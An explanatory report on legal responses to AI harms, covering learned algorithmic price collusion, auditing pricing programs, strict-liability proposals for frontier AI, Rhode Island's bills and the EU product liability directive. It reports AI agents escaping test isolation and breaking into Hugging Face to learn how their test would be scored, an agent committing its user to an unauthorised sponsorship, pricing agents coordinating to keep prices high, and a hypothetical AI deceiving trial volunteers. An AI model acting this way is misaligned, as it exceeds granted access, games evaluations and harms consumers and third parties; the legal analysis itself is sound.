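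Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, attributes the rule to a problem of evidence. Economists define collusion as a scheme of reward and punishment in which each firm keeps its price high while its rivals do, and punishes them if they cut theirs. The scheme exists only in the managers' heads, and from outside it can look the same as two petrol stations raising prices because crude oil went up. Courts therefore look for communication between the firms, which they can observe.

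Learning programs can keep prices high without communicating. Harrington imagines two managers who each adopt a program that experiments with prices in search of profit. Neither manager knows what the other has bought or understands how the programs work. Prices rise, and both managers happily keep their programs. Harrington argues that this doesn't violate Section 1, because the managers never reached any understanding. A company is liable for price-fixing by its employees even if it told them not to. But a program isn't an employee, and Harrington doubts that a court would find a meeting of minds between two programs.

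Some lawyers reply that programmers could have built the software to comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington answers that compliance only means avoiding the kinds of communication that the Act forbids humans to use. A program that reacts to a rival's public prices does only what a manager could lawfully do. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, identifies a similar gap in Article 101, where firms may "unwittingly" let their systems coordinate prices.

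Better foresight wouldn't close this gap. A manager might buy the program because the research led them to fully expect it to learn to collude, but if they made that choice alone, there would still be no agreement with anyone.

### What two simple programs learned

The best-known evidence that programs can learn to keep prices high without an agreement comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which pricing programs competed in a simulated market. The programs were not instructed to collude, could not exchange messages and had no prior information about the market.

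Each program used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. It keeps a table of scores, one for every combination of a situation and a price it could charge. Here a situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices per firm there are 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period the program updates a single score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the next situation)

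The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. In each period, the program either charges the price with the highest score or picks one at random to test it. At first it always chooses at random. After 100,000 periods it still does so about two-thirds of the time, and after a million, less than 2% of the time.

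Each firm's product costs $1 to make. Customers buy from one firm, from the other, or not at all, and firm 1's share of them is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The share falls smoothly as firm 1 raises its price or firm 2 lowers its own.

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the *profit gain*, which is actual profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. It is 0 under full competition and 1 when the firms do as well as a perfect cartel. With 10,000 potential customers, two competing firms would each charge about $1.47 and earn $2,229 per period. If they acted as one monopolist, they would charge about $1.92 and each earn $3,375. When the two programs settled on a single shared price, the most common one was about $1.78, which would earn each firm $3,230. The profit gain at that price is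 (3,230 − 2,229) / (3,375 − 2,229), or about 0.87.

That example is close to the average profit gain, which was 85% over 1,000 runs of the main experiment. The gain stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they explored. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When a competitor kept entering and leaving the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, and the programs often punished price cuts only slightly or not at all.

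High prices don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues tested this by removing the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible. Prices fell nearly to the competitive level. Setting the programs to give little weight to future profits had much the same effect.

They also forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. For example, if both programs charge $1.78 and one is forced down to $1.58, its profit for that period rises from $3,230 to about $3,546 by the formula above. In the next period, its rival drops to about $1.54, while the first program, free to choose again, charges about $1.55 and earns only about $2,490. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Counting future profits, the cut reduced the program's profit by about 3%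 on average and was unprofitable in 96% of cases.

The program contains only a table of numbers in which undercutting has come to score badly. Economists call the rival's response to undercutting a punishment, but nothing in the program represents a penalty or a cartel.

### From the simulation to the petrol station

Programs of this kind learn very slowly. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, programs with typical settings took about 850,000 periods to settle into stable behaviour. At one price change a minute, that is about 19 months, during which a real firm would be charging many prices at random while its costs and customers changed. Harrington reports that an earlier, simpler version of the experiment, with only two possible prices, took 165,000 periods, or 115 days at the same pace, which few managers would tolerate either.

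A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learns there may not carry over. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. So prior training helps, but each pair still has to work out its own way of coordinating.

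Language models largely remove the problem of slow learning, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into a similar two-firm market for runs of 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices, sales and profits, and could leave written plans for its next turn. Its instructions told it to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level, and their plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Adding a reminder that lower prices usually sell more units led to lower prices, though still not competitive ones. A shop owner could easily write the version that leads to higher prices without realising that the wording had any effect.

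Later research has found coordination over more than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) starts from an experiment in which firms run by language models divided several product markets between them without communicating directly. It also cites Affonso (2026), in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. These results make it harder to dismiss the original finding as a quirk of Q-learning, but, like that finding, they come from simulations. Harrington was sceptical of anyone who claimed to know whether programs could learn to collude in real markets.

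The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices, such as how often it changed them. Most of these changes dated from around 2017. A station might also adopt software because its business was already changing, which would make the software's effect hard to isolate, so the researchers used adoption by the station's brand headquarters to predict adoption by the station itself.

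Margins (the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost) rose only at stations that had competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase at about 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs in which both had adopted. The increase took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the software learning gradually.

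The comparison with isolated stations is the most persuasive part of the German study. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, isolated stations should have gained too. But the researchers couldn't inspect the programs, and two neighbours may have bought from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the concern that a supplier could act as the hub of a cartel, with its customers as the "spokes". The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software reduced competition, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to do so independently.

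### Harrington's ban on the pricing rule itself

Harrington proposes prohibiting collusive pricing rules, whether or not the firms have communicated. Unlike a manager's strategy, which is hidden, a program's can in principle be examined.

Harrington illustrates this with a market in which two firms can each charge a low or a high price. Each earns 2 if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Each firm therefore has a reason to undercut the other, but a program can remove its rival's reason by charging the high price until the rival undercuts and then charging the low one for a period. In this simple market, the law could ban any program that reacts to its rival's last price. He doesn't recommend that for real markets, where firms have good reasons to react to one another.

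Harrington suggests using experiments to decide which pricing rules to forbid. Researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets and look for features that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then ban those features in the simulation and check that prices fell. Because the ban would be "per se", a firm that used a forbidden rule would be liable whatever it intended or knew. In this respect the ban resembles those in the EU AI Act that depend on a system's effects. A firm couldn't protect itself by choosing not to test its program. Harrington notes that managers could check whether they were complying by having the program test its own pricing rule regularly.

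In the United States, this would probably require a statute other than the Sherman Act. Harrington suggests section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements.

### Can an auditor tell a collusive rule from a competitive one?

Calvano and colleagues also suggested that authorities could subpoena pricing programs and test them. Their simulated market illustrates what an auditor would look for. Suppose both firms have been charging $1.78 and the auditor changes only the rival's last price. The table compares the price that would earn the firm the most in the next period, if the rival kept its new price, with the average price set by the programs that had learned to collude. The most profitable prices are calculated from the demand formula.

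| Rival's last price | Most profitable immediate reply | Reply of the colluding program |
|---|---|---|
| $1.78 (no cut) | $1.61 | $1.78 |
| $1.74 (small cut) | $1.59 | about $1.54 |
| $1.58 (large cut) | $1.52 | about $1.54 |

After the large cut, the two replies are almost the same. An auditor who saw only the collusive program's reply would have no reason to call it punishment, since any competitive firm would also lower its price. The collusion is visible in the other two rows, where the program passes up an easy profit when its rival's price is high and overreacts when its rival makes a small cut.

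So a test can work, but this one requires knowing exactly how customers respond to prices. The researchers knew because they had written the demand formula. An auditor of a real petrol station would have to estimate demand, and an error of a few cents could make a competitive program look collusive or hide a collusive one.

The auditor would also need to test a program against the rival it learned to collude with. Trained programs lost most of their profit gain when the researchers gave them new partners, so a program that colludes with the station across the road may look fairly harmless when an agency tests it alone. The agency would probably have to obtain both programs, preferably the versions running when prices rose, since programs that keep learning change over time.

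Reading the code would help an auditor understand an algorithm that relies on a small table of scores. Harrington accepts that it would reveal little about deep learning systems, so the auditor would have to feed in prices and record the responses. A language model's written plans might offer clues, but they may not show the real reason for its prices, and evaluations of such models also have limits.

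Harrington measures a test by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that it flags a collusive program divided by the chance that it flags a competitive one. A test that flags 90% of collusive programs and 5% of competitive ones has a ratio of 18. If an agency uses it on 1,000 programs, of which 50 are collusive, it will flag 45 of those 50 and about 48 of the 950 competitive ones. More than half of the flagged programs will be competitive, despite the high ratio. The test would be far more useful in markets where prices already looked suspicious.

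Harrington is optimistic that the useful features of pricing software differ from the collusive ones. For example, a program can estimate demand and adjust quickly to costs without influencing its rivals' future prices. This seems right for many features but is less convincing for fast reactions to competitors, which help a firm keep its customers and also make price cuts less worthwhile for its rivals. An agency could probably prove a case as clear as those in the experiment, but a general ban would need a much more precise definition than anyone has yet produced.

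### What California and New York prohibit

Recent American laws mostly deal with a different problem, in which competing firms use the same pricing software. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing somebody else to adopt the algorithm's recommendations.

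Two petrol stations with separate learning programs would normally fall outside this definition. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that firms using their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected". Stations that separately asked the same language model for prices would be more likely to fall within the definition, because both would arguably be using one methodology. They still wouldn't break the law without a conspiracy or coercion.

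Earlier drafts went further. One version, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025), applied to a firm that used a common algorithm to set prices when it knew or should have known that another firm would use it too. The "should have known" wording, which legislators dropped, is close to a negligence standard and could have covered firms that had never agreed on anything.

The final law does make it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law, because a plaintiff now only has to allege a plausible conspiracy, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action. More plaintiffs may get far enough to demand a firm's pricing program as evidence, though they must still prove a conspiracy to win. A companion law, SB 763, also raised the maximum corporate criminal penalty to $6 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

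New York's rent law, in force since 15 December 2025, comes closer to banning the tool. It applies to software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses the data and recommends rents or lease terms. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), treats a landlord who "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents on such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, so the state doesn't have to show that the landlord ever dealt with another landlord.

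New York's legislators were thinking of shared services such as RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many landlords. But the law's wording might also cover a landlord's own program that gathers competitors' advertised rents, because it doesn't require the data to be confidential or the software to serve more than one landlord. A court would have to decide whether copying rents from public listings counts as collecting them "from" other landlords. If it does, the law prohibits some independent learning by rent-setting programs, and a landlord could be liable without foreseeing that the program would keep rents high.

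The state can't currently enforce part of the law. RealPage sued, and a federal judge in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction after finding the company "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts protected speech, as Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports. The state has asked the judge to reconsider, which RealPage opposes, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. The free-speech argument is strongest for a company that gives recommendations to others. A ban like Harrington's might be easier to defend because it would apply to the rule a firm uses to set its own prices, which looks more like conduct than speech.

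## Proposals to treat advanced AI like blasting or keeping wild animals

Harrington's proposed ban would apply to a firm regardless of what it knew about its pricing program. Courts have applied a similar rule to physical dangers since the nineteenth century. A company that blasts rock must pay anyone hit by the rubble, and a tiger's owner must pay anyone the tiger bites, even if they took every sensible precaution. Several lawyers want courts or legislatures to treat the development of the most advanced AI in the same way. An injured person would then no longer have to show that a careless human decision caused the harm.

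### From a mill reservoir to abnormally dangerous activities

The rule began with a flooded mine in Lancashire. John Rylands had a reservoir dug to supply his cotton mill with water for steam. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), the diggers found five blocked mineshafts in the reservoir bed. Nobody knew that earlier miners had filled them badly, or that they joined tunnels leading to a mine owned by a man named Fletcher. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher closed the mine.

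In *Rylands v Fletcher*, water from Rylands's reservoir flooded Fletcher's mine through disused shafts. Fletcher won, although Rylands had not known that the shafts connected to the mine. Mr Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that anyone who collects on their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the damage if it does escape, even if they were not negligent. The House of Lords agreed two years later, but confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

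American courts turned the idea into liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises such case law in Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 520 of its Second Restatement of Torts gives judges six factors to weigh:

1. whether the activity carries a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
2. whether the resulting harm is likely to be great
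3. whether reasonable care can't eliminate the risk
4. how uncommon the activity is
5. how unsuitable the place is for it
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Third Restatement shortens the test to two requirements. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's value to the community is no longer a factor.

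### What must still be foreseeable

Even under strict liability, a defendant is liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), vibrations from blasting alarmed the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their kittens. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability because blasting is dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not because it might frighten mink.

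English law has a similar limit. Workers at a tannery near Cambridge used a solvent to degrease pelts, and for years before 1976 they regularly spilled small amounts. The solvent sank through the concrete floor into the chalk below and eventually reached a borehole 1.3 miles away, which a water company had bought to supply the public. In *Cambridge Water Co v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords accepted that storing industrial chemicals was just the sort of land use that *Rylands* covers. But the water company lost, because a reasonable supervisor at the time would not have expected small spills to pollute a distant water supply, though he or she might have expected a large one to overcome somebody with fumes. As UK Human Rights Blog summarises the rule, the type of harm must be foreseeable but the mechanism need not be. The House of Lords had made much the same distinction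 in the case of the Edinburgh paraffin lamp.

Suppose a court decided that developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is abnormally dangerous because such models can break into computers and help people make weapons. If an AI agent then broke into a hospital's network by a method nobody had seen before, and a patient died when the equipment failed, the developer would be liable because this is the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous.

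Suppose that months of conversation with a model gave some users a lasting balance disorder, through a process no doctor had ever described. The developer would probably owe them nothing. Strict liability would not apply, because the risk of such an injury was not part of what made the activity abnormally dangerous. A negligence claim would also fail, because a court could call the harm foreseeable only by describing it as broadly as "injury to users' health".

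Later victims would have a stronger claim, because the disorder would by then be known. But the House of Lords refused to make the tannery pay for solvent that kept seeping after people understood the danger, because the tannery could no longer control it. A developer could make the same argument if it had published its model's weights, the adjustable numbers that let anyone copy and run the model.

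### Weil's case for frontier AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued for strict liability since at least 2024. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), he compares the developer to a driver who runs someone over. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, Weil expects a developer that ran all the standard tests to escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew that the model's safeguards were unlikely to hold.

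Strict liability would make developers consider whether to release a model at all, since they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. Weil thinks developers are better placed than regulators to judge this because they know their own systems. Renee Henson reaches a similar conclusion in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), partly because AI developers admit they don't know what their technology can do.

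The main reply comes from Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, whose *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July 2026 manuscript by Weil. Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", and that in those cases a court can't name any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have declined to release the model, and that judges sometimes treat going ahead as the careless act. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid thought that if people couldn't play there without substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

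Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. This would help many claimants who can't see inside a developer's laboratory. But a developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. The victim would then bear the loss, whereas Weil's rule would place it on the developer.

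Weil's proposal keeps the traditional limit to foreseeable harms, so it doesn't cover everything that current science can't predict. It would cover an unpredicted break-in of a predictable kind, but not the balance disorder.

### Damages for disasters that have not happened

Strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Weil argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the claims would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The developer would pay no more for a disaster ten times larger, and after human extinction no one could sue.

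Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, after near misses. He imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough volunteers for a clinical trial of a risky drug, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Compensation would cover their injuries. But the case would also show that the company had deployed a system willing to deceive people, and that a more cautious system of the same kind might have waited for a chance to do much worse. The company would pay punitive damages for that larger risk.

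Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, and one kind of failure would cause $10 trillion of harm. If 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, courts could add $10 billion to the award for each near miss, and the developer's expected payments would match the expected harm. If only ten happen, courts would have to add $1 trillion to each award, which the developer and its insurers couldn't pay. Weil accepts that his proposal fails when near misses are rare.

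In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil also acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malicious or reckless conduct, and that no court has based them on a disaster that didn't occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. They might not be able to change it completely, because the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensatory damages.

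The scheme could also lead developers to prevent embarrassing small failures without making large ones less likely. Weil concedes this in reply to a reader, and would raise damages most where preventing the small harm would also help prevent the large one. This is sensible, but a court would need to know how the two risks are related, and nobody can yet measure that well.

### Whether courts could adopt the rule themselves

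A week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that the existing doctrine on ultrahazardous activities offered a way to decide who should pay. He reasons that safeguards on advanced models will always be imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers remains however careful the developer is. He concedes that courts have normally reserved the doctrine for physical injury and property damage, while the agents in the break-in mostly took data and credentials.

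The break-in is also a weak example of a risk that care can't eliminate, because OpenAI's staff saw agents escape before July and the company could have stopped the tests or isolated the machines more completely. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeal court refused to impose strict liability on a chemical company after a tank car leaked a toxic liquid near Chicago. Judge Posner reasoned that careful maintenance and inspection would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. That reasoning fits the break-in better the more warnings OpenAI ignored.

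Applying the doctrine to released models raises a different problem. Ramakrishnan notes that courts usually apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so a gun shop isn't strictly liable for a shooting. A company that releases a model looks more like the gun shop, while one testing agents on its own machines looks more like a company that does blasting.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon could defeat the claim. Only a few companies train frontier models, which seems to support Weil's argument. But the Third Restatement's commentary treats electricity supply as common usage, even though few companies provide it, because electricity reaches so many people. A court could easily reason the same way about chatbots. Ramakrishnan expects Weil's argument to weaken further as more developers acquire dangerous capabilities.

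The traditional law on animals offers a narrower rule. The owner of a tiger is strictly liable from the start, but the owner of a dog is strictly liable only after having reason to know that this particular dog is dangerous. By 5 July OpenAI had reason to know that its agents could escape, so the rule for dogs would fit the later events well. But it would also favour a company that never monitored its agents.

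Most observers doubt that judges will extend strict liability to AI on their own. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose it if they regard AI as socially useful. In England, the *Rylands* rule now covers little more than isolated escapes from land. UK Human Rights Blog says an escaped agent is "likely to do mischief", but predicts that negligence law will deal with most incidents and that judges will see little need for a new rule.

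### What strict liability might discourage

A legislature could ignore these doctrinal obstacles, but it would still have to decide whether the rule was wise. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes while earning money from only part of the good it does. For example, a developer might have to decide how freely its chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will benefit, and some may avoid an overdose. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer to harm themselves, its cheapest course is to make the chatbot refuse far too often. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) also treats benefits that developers can't charge for as a real difficulty, and recommends targeted changes to tort law rather than a new system.

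Weil responds that customers will pay higher prices for AI if its benefits exceed its risks, and that governments can subsidise benefits to everyone else. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the chatbot's answers, because the developer would receive the money anyway and would still save on damages by refusing.

That reply is persuasive for medical advice, where the helpful answer and the dangerous one may be identical, but much less so for unintended behaviour. Nobody benefits when an agent breaks into another company's servers, so a rule limited to such acts would suppress little that anyone values. It would make some useful work more expensive, including tests of how well models can hack, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better isolation.

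### When the loss is larger than the firm

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a firm a weak incentive to take care when a disaster would bankrupt it. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the cost of each regime plus the expected loss, first for the firm, which can lose no more than $5 billion, and then for society as a whole.

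| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The firm would choose the basic regime, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a firm that takes enough care can escape liability completely, but his numbers only partly support this. If courts required the advanced regime, the firm would adopt it, because it would pay $50 million for safety instead of a total of $60 million under the basic one. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the firm would save money by staying with the basic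 one and risking bankruptcy.

Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the same firm's insurance cover and assets together exceeded about $38 billion, and its premiums reflected the risk, the comprehensive regime would be its cheapest option under strict liability. Weil wants developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so that a cautious insurer would have to approve each training run or release. He rejects a liability cap like the one Congress gave nuclear operators, because a cap removes the reason to prevent the worst accidents.

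But an insurer would have to distinguish a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance, with no record of past catastrophes. Weil admits that this would probably require better methods of testing models. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models have so many uses that nobody can list the ways they might cause harm. Some insurers already sell AI cover to small businesses (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*), but those policies cover much smaller risks. If insurers refused to cover frontier models, a compulsory insurance law would effectively ban them.

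### Rhode Island's bills and a model law for catastrophes

Rhode Island's legislators have considered strict liability two years in a row. In 2025 Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson introduced matching bills on liability for cases where an AI system, in Gu's words, "does something harmful that the user never intended" (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). Weil supported the bills. Committees held both for further study, according to FastDemocracy's pages *HB 5224* (2025) and *SB 358* (2025).

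Carson and three colleagues tried again in February 2026 with House Bill 8052. The bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make developers liable for injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" under two conditions. First, the AI system's conduct would have to count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. Second, neither the user nor any company that modified the system could have intended that conduct or caused it through negligence. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and in June LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) still listed it only as introduced.

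To address the problem of the missing guilty mind, the bill has courts presume that an AI system had whatever intention a human would have had in acting the same way. The developer can't object that AI has no mental states. The agent that noted its access was "arguably unauthorized" would therefore be presumed to have intended to get in.

Other provisions of the Rhode Island bill could limit its strict liability rule. OpenAI was using its own agents, so it was arguably the "user" as well as the developer. If it had used them carelessly, the strict rule would not apply, and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence. A developer would also have a defence if it proved that its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. In the 2025 text, this was a defence to strict liability. The 2026 version made it an "absolute defense" to all liability, including ordinary negligence,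 so in some cases the bill would leave developers better protected than they are now. The injury must also be "proximately caused" by the system, which would let developers argue again about whether the injury was foreseeable.

A model law from the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is narrower but stricter. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Liability begins when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. The developer can't argue in its defence that the model "acted on its own" or unexpectedly.

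The Hugging Face break-in would fall far short of these thresholds. The disorder of balance would qualify once it had seriously injured 500 people within a year, because the proposed law makes a developer liable for "all catastrophic harm" from its model. If the developer has released the weights, however, it is liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm. Of the proposals for strict liability, this one comes closest to covering a harm that nobody could have foreseen, but most people harmed by smaller failures would get nothing from it.

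### Answering for an AI as for an employee

Rhode Island's bill, which compares AI with a human wrongdoer, is closer to *vicarious liability* than to the law on blasting. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. The employee must still have done something wrong, so applying this to AI requires a standard for the AI's conduct, and the bill uses the one that applies to humans.

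An employer usually isn't liable for what an employee does on what lawyers call a frolic. A delivery driver who takes a slightly longer route to get a coffee is still at work, but one who drives to another city to visit a friend is on a frolic. Yao uses this distinction to decide when the user of an AI agent should stop being responsible for it.

Yao calls the equivalent of a frolic *autonomous drift*. A court would examine the agent's log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act. An agent that chooses a bad way of pursuing the goal hasn't drifted. For example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship was unauthorised, but it was a way to get him to Davos. A companion chatbot that gradually begins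 encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm has drifted, because no chain of steps connects that encouragement to anything the user asked for.

When an agent drifts from the user's plan, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product, because the developer built an agent that could abandon the plan without checking. This is fair to users, who can rarely prevent drift. But nearly every current agent can depart from its instructions, so the test might make every agent defective. Claimants relying on American product law would also often still have to show that the risk was foreseeable.

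OpenAI's agents probably didn't drift in Yao's sense. They broke into Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI would score their test, so a clear chain of reasoning connected the intrusion to their assigned task. An employee who did the same would have been trying, however badly, to do the job, and the employer would probably have to pay. Yao would likewise hold the developer responsible for letting agents take such a drastic step without human approval.

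Yao's method also works only if someone can read the log. The developer usually keeps it, so Yao would have courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them. Even a complete record can be hard to use, because it may be as long as the message board that OpenAI's agents left.

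## The EU's new product liability rules and the defence that a defect could not have been discovered

Europe already has a version of the strict liability that Weil wants for frontier AI, although it applies to defective products rather than dangerous activities. Since the 1980s, European manufacturers have had to pay when a defective product injures someone, even if they were careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends that rule to software, including AI systems. It also keeps the defence that the developer of an unpredictable system is most likely to need, which protects manufacturers who can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect.

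A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws that implement this one. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

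Delay matters because people normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. Someone hurt in Austria might have to rely on the old law, which leaves unclear whether software is a product.

### Who pays, and for which harms

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes. If the defect is in a model the company bought from another firm, an injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, its importer or authorised representative is also liable. Terms of service can't exclude any of this liability.

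Only individuals can claim, and only for three kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

The list leaves out most of the unintended behaviour in the earlier cases. Customers waiting for a refund that a chatbot had promised, drivers who overpaid for petrol, and the man whose agent bought a sponsorship in Davos lost only money. Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI's agents mostly copied its data rather than destroying it.

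Bad advice from a chatbot is a harder case. The directive covers software but not information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is also information. The injured user would reply that the newspaper only printed somebody's mistake, whereas the chatbot's software produced the answer. The user has the better argument, but the directive doesn't settle the point.

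### Unexpected behaviour as a defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect", or than the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect. The manufacturer's intentions and knowledge do not matter at this stage.

Suppose a company sells a family a home assistant built on a language model. The assistant turns on their cooker without being asked, and the kitchen burns down. In the EU's test for defects, foreseeability applies mainly to how people use a product. The family must have been using the assistant in a reasonably foreseeable way, but they don't have to show that anyone could have foreseen what it did with the cooker. American design-defect tests, by contrast, often depend on whether the risk was foreseeable.

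Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. Recital 32 explains that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide judges but don't create rules by themselves. Abungu similarly argues that developers who choose an unpredictable design shouldn't be able to use its unpredictability as an excuse.

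A court could read the recital narrowly, as being only about systems that learn after sale. Most language models don't learn after sale, because the developer fixes their weights before release. But the family would hardly need the recital if the model was fixed, since its tendency to turn on cookers already existed when the company sold it.

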